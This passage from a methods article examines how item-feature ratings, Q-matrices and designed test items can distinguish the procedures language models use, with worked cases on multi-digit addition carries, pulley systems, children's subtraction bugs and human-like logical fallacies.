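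The ratings also help explain why a model's scores differ between benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B solved 90.5% of GSM8K but only 13.3% of the hard part of OlymMATH, although both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K item has a quantitative reasoning demand of 2, while the hard OlymMATH items are around 4 or 5. The ratings can also reveal mislabelled benchmarks. Scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended heavily on how well a language model scans the information it is given.

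### How ADeLe differs from the LLTM

In their supplement, Zhou and colleagues compare the rated items to a Q-matrix and say that their approach resembles the LLTM in how it uses demands. They value the LLTM because it can predict the difficulty of new items. But the LLTM gives each respondent a single ability, and its weights can change when the group of respondents changes, which happens every few months with language models. ADeLe fixes the demand levels in advance and estimates 18 abilities for one language model from that model's answers alone.

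To estimate an ability, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand exceeds the one in question. For knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They then plot the language model's success against the demand level and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time. They would prefer "pure" items that make only one demand, but such items are rare. Abstraction, for instance, correlates above .8 with both metacognition and logical reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates depend on these correlations and so may be poorly calibrated.

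For studying procedure, a more basic difference is that an LLTM weight belongs to a step, such as finding another rule, while an ADeLe level is closer to a judgement of how hard the item is in one respect. As a rule of thumb, the researchers set the levels so that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ would solve an item at level $l$, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. Such ratings predict which items language models fail. This is useful but not very surprising, and it doesn't show how either people or language models solve the items.

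ADeLe also treats repeated steps differently from a process model. If an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a process model would list ten additions. ADeLe leaves the quantitative reasoning demand unchanged and raises the extraneous "volume" demand. This makes sense for measuring capability, but studying procedure requires the individual steps, because the process model makes predictions about them.

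### Predicting success without identifying a procedure

A language model could answer the puzzle about the five groups by applying logical rules, by representing the groups as overlapping circles, or by recalling a similar exercise. All three procedures could fail more often as the logical reasoning level rises. A predictor that uses the level would then be equally accurate whichever procedure the model used.

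A model can predict well without features that correspond to anything in a solution. On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned language model predicted as well as the demand ratings did, without using any named demands. The ratings predicted better on new benchmarks, which is good evidence that they capture something general about items. The random forest has no single weight for each demand, because the effect of one demand on its prediction can depend on the others. If it predicts well, an evaluator still cannot conclude that the demands add up, as in an LLTM, or combine in any other particular way.

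### Skill profiles from machine-written labels

Other researchers use a language model to list the skills each item needs. They then estimate how well each respondent has mastered each skill, using statistical models that are related to DINA but use neural networks and treat mastery as a matter of degree.

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added skill labels to 9,523 items from five benchmarks and covered 3,811 language models. GPT-4o-mini read each item and listed two to four skills, which produced 13,276 different labels. A clustering program then merged labels with similar wording into 100 skills. The resulting skills are uneven. One of them, "truthfulness of nested statements", covers 1,880 items, including both chains of people accusing each other of lying and a story about causal responsibility.

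Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 item-skill pairs and accepted 83.6% of them. They judged only whether an assigned skill was needed, so nobody knows how often a needed skill is missing. The profiles were very stable when Arda and colleagues retrained the statistical model, with an average correlation of .96. But every run used the same Q-matrix, and a wrong Q-matrix can give equally stable results.

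They also tested whether the profiles measure more than general ability, a check that many such studies omit. For each skill, they correlated the language models' estimated mastery with their accuracy on held-out items for that skill. The average correlation was .35 when controlling for overall accuracy, .135 when controlling for accuracy on each benchmark, and .021 when controlling for accuracy on each of 38 subtasks. The skill labels therefore added almost nothing to knowing which subtasks a language model is good at.

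The model's predictions were limited in a similar way. For new items from the same benchmarks, its AUC was .72, compared with .75 for a statistical model with unnamed dimensions. When the researchers left two benchmarks out of the training, the AUC on those benchmarks fell to .469, no better than chance. One of the two, a test of following instructions, requires some skills that never occur in the other benchmarks, but most of its items involve only skills the model had been trained on.

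In another of their checks, GPT-4o-mini labelled the skills for 2,470 mathematics and science items, both with and without a worked solution. The two sets of labels overlapped by .37, where 1 is identical, while two runs without the solution overlapped by .73. A second language model, used as a judge, did not favour either set overall. The labels therefore depend on which solution the labeller uses, and the language models under test may have used a different one.

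*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for 41 language models and 35 mathematical abilities. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities but only a random 10% of the item labels, and corrected the rest where they found systematic errors. The paper's main validity check correlates each estimated ability with accuracy on the items labelled with it. The estimate comes from those same items, so a fairly high correlation is likely even if the label is wrong.

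They also found that 14 of 19 abilities correlated above .5 between every pair of three benchmarks. Strong language models tend to do better at all kinds of mathematics, so even meaningless labels could produce such correlations, and unlike Arda and colleagues, they did not remove the effect of overall accuracy. Their predictions for new items reached AUCs of .77 to .89. But two of the three baselines gave every new item the same chance of success, which guarantees an AUC of .50, and the third guessed at random. A predictor based on question length or on shuffled labels would have been a better baseline.

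### Designed and added features compared

**Correlated features.** An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark cannot vary the items' features independently, so some features may be correlated. If two features correlate at .8, estimating their separate weights takes nearly three times as many items as if they were uncorrelated. In MMLU, the number of reasoning operations correlates at .985 with question length, so separating those two would take about 34 times as many items. Adding items would not correct for a correlated feature that the evaluator did not measure.

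**Missing steps.** Designed tests miss steps too, as the number series with two different multipliers showed. But there the evaluator could compare several items from the same template and see that one was far too hard. Most benchmark items don't share a template, so unexplained difficulty is hard to trace. Some of it comes from faults in the items themselves. A separate review had checked 5,984 of the MMLU items and flagged 374 as faulty, and these were about 2 logits harder than the rest.

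**Label error.** When a program builds an item from a template, the item's features are known, although the theory behind the template may still be wrong. Labels added to existing items contain ordinary mistakes, which usually shrink a feature's apparent effect. Suppose a skill adds 1 logit to difficulty, and 84% of the items labelled with it need it, roughly the share that the annotators accepted. If 5% of the unlabelled items also need it, the labelled items will be 0.79 logits harder on average. If 30% do, the difference falls to 0.54. If a study doesn't check the unlabelled items for missing skills, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

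Adding features to existing benchmarks takes much less work than building item generators. The human raters for ADeLe needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale. At that rate, one person would have needed at least 2,900 hours to produce the 289,944 ratings, which GPT-4o produced automatically. The same rubrics work for chemistry, law and arithmetic, whereas a matrix generator produces only matrices. Zhou and colleagues considered calibrating their scales with generated items that had increasing numbers of reasoning components, but decided that the resulting scales would be too narrow and not comparable with each other.

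An evaluator can also use a benchmark to find promising features and then test them by changing the items. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, showed a language model easy and hard items and asked it to suggest why some were harder. A second model marked which other items had each feature. In GSM8K, problems in which one intermediate result feeds the next calculation were about 1.5 logits harder than the rest. The largest effect, 3.7 logits, came from the 1% of items whose official answer appeared to be wrong.

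Cui and colleagues then edited questions to add or remove a feature, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and report that difficulty changed in the expected direction. This is much better evidence than a correlation across unrelated items, because each edited question can be compared with its original. But the comparison isolates the feature's effect only if the edit changes nothing else. Adding an intermediate calculation to a word problem, for example, usually also adds a sentence and another number, so the edited version would also be harder for a language model that does worse on longer questions.

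## Designing items that separate rival procedures

To tell rival procedures apart by item difficulty, an evaluator needs items for which the procedures predict different difficulty rankings or different-sized gaps in difficulty.

### When two Q-matrices fit equally well

Suppose one process model says that each rule makes a matrix item harder, and a rival says that each figure does. An evaluator has three items:

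| Item | Rules | Figures | Difficulty from rules (−1 + 0.8 per rule) | Difficulty from figures (−1.4 + 0.4 per figure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The number of figures is always twice the number of rules plus one. A model that gives each rule any weight therefore predicts exactly the same difficulties as a model that gives each figure half that weight and has a lower constant, so testing more respondents can't distinguish between the two.

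*Equivalent Linear Logistic Test Models* (Bechger, Verstralen and Verhelst, 2000) gives the general condition. Two Q-matrices always fit equally well if their columns, together with a column of ones for the constant, span the same space. This means the evaluator can build each column of either matrix by adding multiples of the other's columns and the column of ones.

Equivalence can be checked by putting the two matrices and the column of ones side by side and computing the rank, the number of columns left after dropping, one at a time, any that is a weighted sum of the rest. Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010) prove in *The Equivalence of LLTMs Depends on the Design* that two LLTMs with the same number of estimable weights are equivalent exactly when this rank is one more than the number of weights. In the example, each account has one weight and the rank is two, so the accounts are equivalent.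 Adding a fourth item with two rules and seven figures raises the rank to three, so the accounts are no longer equivalent. The rule account gives the new item a difficulty of 0.6, and the figure account gives it 1.4.

Tests with very few items can't separate rival procedures. Two weights and a constant can reproduce any three item difficulties, so on a three-item test all Q-matrices with two estimable weights are equivalent.

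Rival models are also hard to separate when they fit the data almost equally well. Bechger and colleagues reanalysed the answers of 300 people to five items, which supposedly needed two operations. Reducing the number of times item 5 needed the first operation from two to zero improved the fit about as much as reducing the number for item 4 from two to one. The two resulting Q-matrices are not equivalent, but the researchers concluded that only substantive arguments could decide between them.

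If one group of language models answers the short items and another answers the long ones, a difference in ability between the groups can look like a difference in difficulty between the items. Accounts that disagree only about that difference in difficulty then fit the data equally well. The simplest remedy is to give every item to every language model.

The condition assumes that the weights can take any value, so an account that restricts them can still fail on items where the Q-matrices fit equally well. Suppose every item has four features, and each feature either follows a changing rule or stays constant. A rival account on which constant features cause the difficulty fits as well as the rule account, but only with a negative weight, which contradicts its claim that constant features add difficulty. An account that predicts actual success rates is even more restrictive, and researchers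 have tested one for addition.

### A one-digit lookahead for addition

People add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it, but language models write the answer from left to right. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a language model has to account in advance for a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead. If $t$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, the carry must be one of

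$$\left\lfloor \frac{t}{10} \right\rfloor \quad\text{or}\quad \left\lfloor \frac{t + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest carry that the next column could receive, which is 1 when adding two numbers and 3 when adding four. If both expressions give the same value, the carry is certain. Otherwise, the heuristic picks one of the two values at random.

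For 147 + 293, the middle digits sum to 13, so the carry is 1 whatever the units digits are. For 147 + 255, they sum to 9, so the carry is 0 or 1 depending on the units, and the first digit will be wrong half the time. With two numbers, 9 is the only ambiguous sum. With four numbers, there are nine: 7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy on the first digit by averaging over the possible sums, 19 of them for two numbers and 37 for four:

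$$\frac{18 + 0.5}{19} = 97.4\% \qquad\qquad \frac{28 + 9 \times 0.5}{37} = 87.8\%$$

This treats all sums as equally likely, but ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9 and only one sums to 0. With random digits, the ambiguous sums come up in 10% of additions of two numbers and 30% of additions of four, so the heuristic predicts about 95% and 85%.

With two numbers and no worked example in the prompt, Gemma-2-2B got the first digit right 92.2% of the time, Mistral-7B 94.0% and Gemma-2-9B 98.8%. Baeumel and colleagues describe the heuristic as an upper bound on performance, but Gemma-2-9B exceeded even their own figure for it and made about a quarter of the errors that the corrected figure implies. For four numbers, they reported about 79% for Mistral-7B and about 83% for an older Gemma model in an earlier version of the paper.

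The four-number figures are close to the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it because almost any account predicts that adding more numbers is harder.

### Five kinds of addition

A better test compares additions that differ in which carries they need. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 additions of each of five kinds and scored the first digit separately:

| Example | Middle digits sum to | Carries | Lookahead prediction | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
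|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | 11 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 2 | 50% | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 0 | 50% | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The last row separates the lookahead account from its obvious rival, in which each carry makes an addition harder. Under the rival account, 256 + 142 is as easy as 231 + 124 because neither has any carries. Under the lookahead account, the first digit of the answer to 256 + 142 is hard, because the middle digits sum to 9 and a language model that looks no further can't rule out a carry into the first digit.

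All three language models did much worse on these carry-free additions than on additions with a carry, like 252 + 163. This is strong evidence against carry counting. Without the last row, the additions with the most carries would also have been the hardest, as carry counting predicts.

The results don't fit the lookahead account as stated, though, since all six accuracies in the bottom two rows are well above 50%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add the carry when uncertain, but such a tendency can't explain the results either. A language model that ignores the units can't distinguish the bottom two kinds, so it must add the carry equally often in both. If it adds the carry 94% of the time, it gets 94% of the fourth kind right and only 6% of the fifth. However often it adds the carry, the two accuracies should sum to about 100%. Instead, they sum to 148% for Mistral-7B,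 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B.

These language models must therefore have used some information from the units column. The results look as if Mistral-7B mixed two strategies, taking the units into account on 48% of the ambiguous additions and guessing on the rest, but other explanations are possible.

### What the probes add

Baeumel and colleagues got the idea for the heuristic from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a particular quantity from a language model's internal state. They trained the probes on 4,500 additions and tested them on 500. Just before Mistral-7B and the Gemma-2 models generated the first digit of the answer, the probes could predict that digit well. They were less accurate on the middle digit but still clearly better than on the last, where accuracy stayed below 24% in every layer (chance is about 10%).

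This supports the idea that the units have little influence on the first digit, but the probes tested for the last digit of the answer, which doesn't determine whether the units produce a carry. The units affect the first digit only when they produce a carry. For example, 1 + 1 and 7 + 5 both give answers ending in 2, but only 7 + 5 produces a carry. A language model could keep track of the carry without representing the last digit, and these probes wouldn't detect it.

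One version of the paper also reports an intervention on Gemma-2-9B. While the model worked on 347 + 231, which has no carry, the researchers replaced activity in the neurons associated with the tens digit with activity from 347 + 482, where the tens column produces a carry. The probability of the correct first digit, 5, fell by about 50 percentage points, and that of 6 rose by about 49. The tens column therefore influences the first digit, as the lookahead account requires, but any account in which the model anticipates carries would predict the same result. Under the lookahead account, the units also have no influence on the first digit, which the intervention did not test.

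### A rival that the five kinds don't exclude

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) suggests a different procedure, in which a language model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity from all the columns to the right, then rounds down. For the first digit of a three-digit addition, this "carry potential" is a tenth of the tens sum plus a hundredth of the units sum. For 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, which correctly rounds down to a carry of 1. The estimate is noisy, so a potential of 1.02 will sometimes come out below 1 and round down to 0. When Qwen3-4B added three ten-digit numbers, its errors were concentrated where the potential was close to a whole number, as this account predicts.

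The noisy-rounding account also predicts that the bottom two kinds of addition are hard, because a middle sum of 9 puts the potential between 0.90 and 1.08. For random digits and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, it predicts accuracies of 68% for additions like 246 + 155 and 76% for those like 256 + 142. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The match is less impressive than it looks because 0.05 is a value that happens to fit, but the same value also gives predicted accuracies of at least 97% for the other three kinds. To fit Gemma-2-9B, the account would need less noise and some preference for carrying.

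The five kinds of addition were good at separating lookahead from carry counting, but they are poor at separating it from noisy rounding. Other additions can do that. The percentages below are predicted accuracies on the first digit, again with noise of 0.05:

| Addition | Tens sum | Units sum | Carry potential | Lookahead | Noisy rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 + 151 = 392 | 9 | 2 | 0.92 | 50% | 95% |
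| 254 + 145 = 399 | 9 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 58% |
| 250 + 152 = 402 | 10 | 2 | 1.02 | 100% | 66% |
| 249 + 149 = 398 | 8 | 18 | 0.98 | 100% | 66% |
| 272 + 163 = 435 | 13 | 5 | 1.35 | 100% | 100% |

The two accounts rank 241 + 151 and 250 + 152 in opposite orders by difficulty. These items would also test whether Mistral-7B uses the units only some of the time. If it does, the 50% figures would rise, but 250 + 152 would still be easy and 241 + 151 would still be about as hard as 254 + 145.

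### Larger and newer language models

The lookahead study used small language models from 2023 and 2024, which answered without a reasoning trace. With a trace, a language model can write out the carries from right to left before giving the answer, so it doesn't need to look ahead.

Baeumel and colleagues did also test Llama-3, including the much larger 70B version. Llama-3 writes three digits at a time, so they used six-digit numbers and looked at the thousands digit, the last one in the first group:

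| Kind of addition | Carries | Llama-3-70B, thousands digit |
|---|---|---|
| No carry | 0 | 79% |
| Carry from the hundreds | 1 | 67% |
| Carry from the tens, passing through the hundreds | 2 | 48% |

They take the low figure in the last row as evidence that the 70B version uses the same heuristic. But the experiment omitted the most useful kind of addition, in which the hundreds digits sum to 9 and nothing carries. Carry counting and lookahead both predict that the last row will be hardest. Carry counting also predicts the drop between the first two rows, while lookahead predicts no difference there. In logits the two drops are 0.6 and 0.8, close to the equal steps predicted by an LLTM with a single weight for carries. With 100 additions of each kind the figures are imprecise, but they don't support lookahead over carry counting.

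More recent language models still make mistakes around carries. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several language models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were what they call close carry errors, in which the first wrong digit was off by one and the column to its right summed to 9 or 10. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often misaligned the two numbers. On additions with 15 close carries, the errors were roughly consistent with each close carry having the same independent chance of going wrong, particularly for Gemma 3 27B.

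Carry errors in columns that sum to about 10 fit both lookahead and noisy rounding. Bie and colleagues include any incoming carry in the column sum, so a sum of 10 can be 5 + 5, or 4 + 5 plus a carry. Noisy rounding can make both cases hard, while lookahead makes only 4 + 5 plus a carry hard. The researchers could compare the two accounts by splitting their existing errors into these two cases.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. An evaluator comparing carry patterns should therefore keep the length fixed.

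An account that works for addition may not extend even to closely related tasks. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested noisy rounding on multiplication with small language models, including Qwen3.5-2B. For products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting version of the account predicted Qwen3.5-2B's errors worse than a flat line would. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, its answer for that digit usually still had the correct parity (93% of the time, against 44% expected by chance), which neither carry account predicts.

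### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, separate two procedures for estimating a pulley system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. They gave language models the drawing code for each system and asked for its advantage. A model could work this out by following how the ropes carry the force, or could just count the pulleys, since systems with more pulleys tend to have a larger advantage. To weaken this link, the researchers added redirect pulleys, which change a rope's direction without changing the advantage.

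Two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus gave the exact answer only 23 to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. The number of pulleys was the best predictor of their estimates. Once the researchers controlled for it and other features, the true advantage had a small positive effect for GPT-4o and essentially no effect or a slightly negative one for the other models. This suggests that the models were counting pulleys, but Robertson and Wolff proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and pulley count and advantage were still correlated. They recommend separating pulley count from advantage further.

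The follow-up experiments are better tests because both systems in each pair had the same number of pulleys, so a model that only counted pulleys would be expected to score 50%. When one system worked and the other was a jumble of disconnected parts, the language models picked the working one 80.7% of the time, so they were evidently not only counting. When the parts of the non-working system were connected but transferred no force to the weight, accuracy fell to 50.8%. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the only two models tested in both experiments, had scored 71% and 92% on the jumbled systems. It seems they could recognise a jumbled system but not trace the force through the ropes.

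When two systems have the same number of pulleys, the counting account predicts chance performance, which is also what a language model that doesn't understand the question would produce. Pairs on which the two procedures give opposite answers would be more informative. For example, one system could have five pulleys and a mechanical advantage of 2, and the other four pulleys and a mechanical advantage of 4. A language model that counts pulleys would reliably choose the five-pulley system, which is wrong.

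### Choosing items by simulation

In the addition example, a few minutes of arithmetic were enough to find items that separate lookahead from noisy rounding. For more complicated procedures, it is easier to let a computer find them:

1. **Write each rival as a program.** The program takes an item and returns an answer, including the mistakes the account predicts. Writing it forces the evaluator to settle details that a verbal description leaves open, such as what happens when the carry is ambiguous. Any unknown quantity, such as the amount of noise, becomes a setting.
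2. **Simulate answers to a large pool of items.** Run every program many times on each item, over the whole plausible range of its settings. Otherwise, an item may separate two accounts only because one of them has an unlucky setting.
3. **Keep the items on which the predictions diverge.** These can be rare. In only about 2% of random three-digit additions is the carry potential within 0.04 of 1 without a middle sum of 9, so a random test of 1,000 additions would include about 19 of the most useful kind, like 250 + 152. It is worth adding some items on which all the programs agree, such as 272 + 163. If a language model fails those, none of the accounts is right.
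4. **Check that the chosen items can identify the right program.** Simulate answers from one program, fit all the rivals to them, and see whether the true one wins. Repeat this for each program. The five kinds of addition would do badly on this check for lookahead with occasional use of the units and noisy rounding, because both can produce accuracies of around 70% in the bottom two rows.
5. **Fix the predictions before collecting answers.** Write down what each account predicts for each kind of item and which results would count against it. This should include the scoring, since the lookahead account makes a prediction about the first digit and not only about the whole answer.
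6. **Test on fresh items.** As with a revised Q-matrix, answers that the evaluator used to choose the noise level or to come up with an account can't also test it.

A test like this can consist of only twenty additions like 250 + 152. The lookahead account predicts that a language model will solve them all, whereas under noisy rounding with noise of 0.05, the chance of twenty correct first digits is less than one in 4,000. A stronger model may have so little noise that a potential of 1.02 would rarely cause an error. The evaluator then needs longer numbers, which allow potentials closer to 1. In 2501 + 1501, for instance, the potential for the first digit is 1.002.

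Sometimes the programs predict the same accuracy on every item the generator can produce. Difficulty data then can't separate the procedures, so the evaluator has to compare something else, such as which wrong answers each program gives.

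## Predicting wrong answers from theories of human reasoning

Two procedures that fail on the same items may still give different wrong answers. For example, one child may always subtract the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, while another borrows a ten when necessary but forgets to take it off the next column.

| Subtraction | Correct answer | Smaller digit from larger | Borrowing without paying back |
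|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 23 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 |
| 81 − 37 | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| 62 − 27 | 35 | 45 | 45 |

Both children get the first item right and the other three wrong, so no amount of difficulty data will distinguish them. A single answer of 46 to 63 − 29 is probably enough to show which rule a child is using. The last item doesn't help, because the two rules give the same answer whenever the lower units digit is exactly five larger than the upper one.

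A predicted wrong answer is also hard to produce by accident. If a careless child's wrong answers are spread evenly over ten values, the chance that three in a row match a given rule's predictions is one in a thousand. This only works if each question has many possible wrong answers. A yes/no question has only one, so every error matches the prediction, and on a question with four options a random error matches it a third of the time.

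### Faulty rules in children's arithmetic

The classic case is a set of 1978 studies by John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, which found that pupils' subtraction mistakes often came from "bugs". VanLehn's *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* describes bugs as small, local misconceptions that cause systematic errors. There were surprisingly many different bugs.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, report that two diagnostic programs, BUGGY and DEBUGGY, had analysed the work of thousands of pupils. A diagnosis predicts which problems a pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. The researchers accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test, so coincidence was an unlikely explanation. They distinguished bugs from slips, in which a pupil does something unintended.

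An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), describes a boy whose teacher thought for much of the school year that his arithmetic errors were random. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry and forgot the units digit. For 2975 + 1828 he wrote 3191. Working from the right, he wrote 1 for 5 + 8 = 13, 9 for 7 + 2, 1 for 9 + 8 = 17, and 3 for 2 + 1. The sum came from a word problem he had set up correctly, but the teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems too. He made the same mistake in multiplication, writing 4 for 8 × 6. If a rule inferred from one task also predicts the wrong digits in another, that is much stronger evidence than a low score on both.

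A researcher who can invent a new rule for every odd answer will always find a match. Brown and VanLehn tried to prevent this with a theory of where bugs come from. In their theory, a pupil with an incomplete procedure gets stuck, for example when trying to borrow from a zero, and improvises a way to continue. The theory must generate the bugs that pupils show without generating absurd ones that no expert would expect.

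Many errors still don't fit. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, estimated that such programs could not diagnose about half of children. Repeated sampling makes diagnosis easier with a language model, because a slip should vary between attempts, while a bug should keep producing the same wrong answer.

### The ace and the king

For subtraction, researchers collected the wrong rules from pupils' work. A theory of human reasoning can instead predict wrong answers to problems that nobody has tried yet. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, did this with the erotetic theory of reasoning, developed by the philosopher Philipp Koralus and others. "Erotetic" means having to do with questions. Their example has two premises:

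- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In experiments, about 60% of people said it follows that Mary has an ace. This is a mistake, because Sally could have a king while the second alternative is the true one, with John holding a queen and someone else a jack.

According to the theory, people treat the first premise as a question with two possible answers and the second premise as information that settles it. They compare each answer with the new information and keep the one that matches best. Sally's king matches the king in the first answer and nothing in the second, so they drop the second and are left with the answer in which Mary has an ace.

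They can recover by asking another question, such as whether there could also be a king in John's case. This adds an alternative with John's queen, a jack and a king. Sally's king matches that alternative too, so the alternative stays, and it no longer follows that Mary has an ace.

The same steps often lead to correct conclusions. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, give the example "if there is an ace, there is a king; there is an ace". The first premise raises two possibilities, an ace with a king or no ace. The second premise selects the possibility with the ace, so the reasoner correctly concludes that there is a king. On this theory, someone who gets the card problem wrong is using a procedure that usually gives them the right answer.

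### Generating problems with a predicted fallacy

The program PyETR calculates what the erotetic theory predicts for a given set of premises. Richardson and colleagues started from a small bank of logical forms and altered them at random, for instance by negating a statement or adding an alternative. They added premises until the problem was the right size and PyETR predicted a single definite conclusion that was logically invalid. They generated 400 problems this way and dropped 17 that turned out not to meet these conditions.

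They then put the remaining 383 into words using twelve themes, such as alchemy and newly discovered planets, so that a language model was unlikely to have seen them in training. The question was always what, if anything, follows, and the prompt said that possibly nothing does. Here is one of the problems, slightly shortened:

- Either moon 2 is not visible to the naked eye, or it is.
- Either asteroid B is visible to the naked eye, or moon 2 is.

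Claude 3.7 Sonnet concluded that moon 2 is visible, as PyETR predicted, although it could be the asteroid instead.

Another language model translated the answers into logical notation. One program checked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, and PyETR checked whether the theory predicts that people would accept it. An invalid conclusion that the theory predicts people would accept counted as a human-like fallacy.

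The 38 language models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5, gave valid answers 40.6% of the time on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy was not related to general capability, which the researchers measured by ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. But the share of a language model's errors that matched the theory's predictions rose with capability (ρ = 0.360, p = .0265). It also rose with estimated training compute for the 19 language models that had an estimate (ρ = 0.489).

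This correlation doesn't mean that more capable language models committed more fallacies, because the share of all answers that were predicted fallacies showed no significant relation to capability. The correlation is also modest, and its p-value is calculated as if the 38 language models were independent, although seven came from Anthropic and seven from Mistral.

Richardson and colleagues write that they "do not advance any particular mechanistic claim". They describe overlap between two sets of errors, which need not have a common cause. They also don't compare the theory's predictions with those of simpler rules. In the moon problem, a language model that just asserts whatever statement appears in both premises would also conclude that moon 2 is visible. That rule can't explain the predicted error in other problems. Suppose a hand of cards has an ace and a queen, or else a king and a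 jack, and we learn that it has an ace. The theory predicts the fallacious conclusion that there is a queen, which is mentioned only once. Reporting results separately for the two kinds of problem would show how much of the overlap needs the theory to explain it.

According to mental models theory, a rival psychological account, people imagine a few concrete cases that fit the premises and draw their conclusion from those cases. The theory makes matching predictions on a number of deductive problems, so some of the same successes could also support it.

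### Reversing the premises

The erotetic theory also predicts that the fallacy in the card problem will be rarer if the premise about Sally's king comes first, although the order of the premises makes no logical difference. According to the theory, reasoners have no alternatives to drop at that point, and they keep both alternatives when these are introduced afterwards. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica report that people do make this kind of mistake less often when the premises are reversed.

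When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order of the premises, between 20% and 88% of each language model's fallacies became valid answers. The reduction in fallacies was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models.

This is weaker support than it looks, because the count includes only problems on which a language model had just committed the fallacy. Some of those answers would probably have changed if the researchers had asked again, and the count leaves out any new fallacies in the reversed order. In the paper's example, the theme also changed, from psychic powers to bioengineered organisms. The obvious control is to repeat the problem in its original order with a new theme.

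The theory doesn't always predict that reversal will help. In the moon problem, "moon 2 is visible" is the only alternative in either premise that has a match in the other, so it is selected whichever premise comes first. The paper's example of a blocked fallacy has this form. Gemma 2 9B committed the fallacy in one order and avoided it in the other. The theory predicts the fallacy in both orders, so its reason why reversal helps doesn't explain this result.

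An evaluator could make this a much better test by running PyETR on every reversed problem and separating the problems where the predicted fallacy disappears from those where it remains. If a language model drops alternatives as the theory describes, reversal should help mainly in the first group. If reversal helps equally in both groups, something else explains the effect.

The paper's prompts also told the language models to answer immediately, although reasoning models had up to 2,400 tokens to think. At least one reasoning model, o1-mini, committed few of the predicted fallacies. Its published test statistic implies just two, one of which disappeared on reversal.

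### Placing a language model among simulated reasoners

In an older study, *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tried to describe the reasoning process more specifically. They gave syllogisms to four sizes of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and compared the models' answers with those of 139 people. A syllogism has two premises, such as "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people conclude that no artists are chemists. The valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists, made up only 3% of human answers.

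There are 64 forms of syllogism, 27 of which have a valid conclusion. The best version of PaLM 2 was right about 75% of the time on those 27, compared with about 50% for people. The forms it often got wrong were also hard for people, but it solved several others that most people get wrong. The larger versions were somewhat more prone to the typical human fallacies, which agrees with the later finding about more capable language models and the erotetic theory.

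Eisape and colleagues interpreted these answers using mReasoner, a program based on mental models theory. Given "some artists are bakers" and "some bakers are chemists", it might represent three people: one who is all three, one who is an artist and a baker, and one who is only an artist. From these it concludes that some artists are chemists. It may then search for a counterexample, for instance by splitting the first person into an artist-baker and a baker-chemist. If it finds one, it either answers that nothing follows or gives a weaker conclusion.

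Four settings control how many people mReasoner imagines, how varied they can be, how often it searches for counterexamples, and how it reacts to finding one. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of these settings, of which 923 finished in time. They described each combination with 216 numbers, which recorded how often it gave each of eight conclusions to each of the 27 syllogisms. A single dimension captured 77% of the variation between combinations, and it mostly reflected how often the program searched for counterexamples. When they placed PaLM 2 in the same space, the larger versions were further along this dimension. They concluded that larger language models reason more deliberately.

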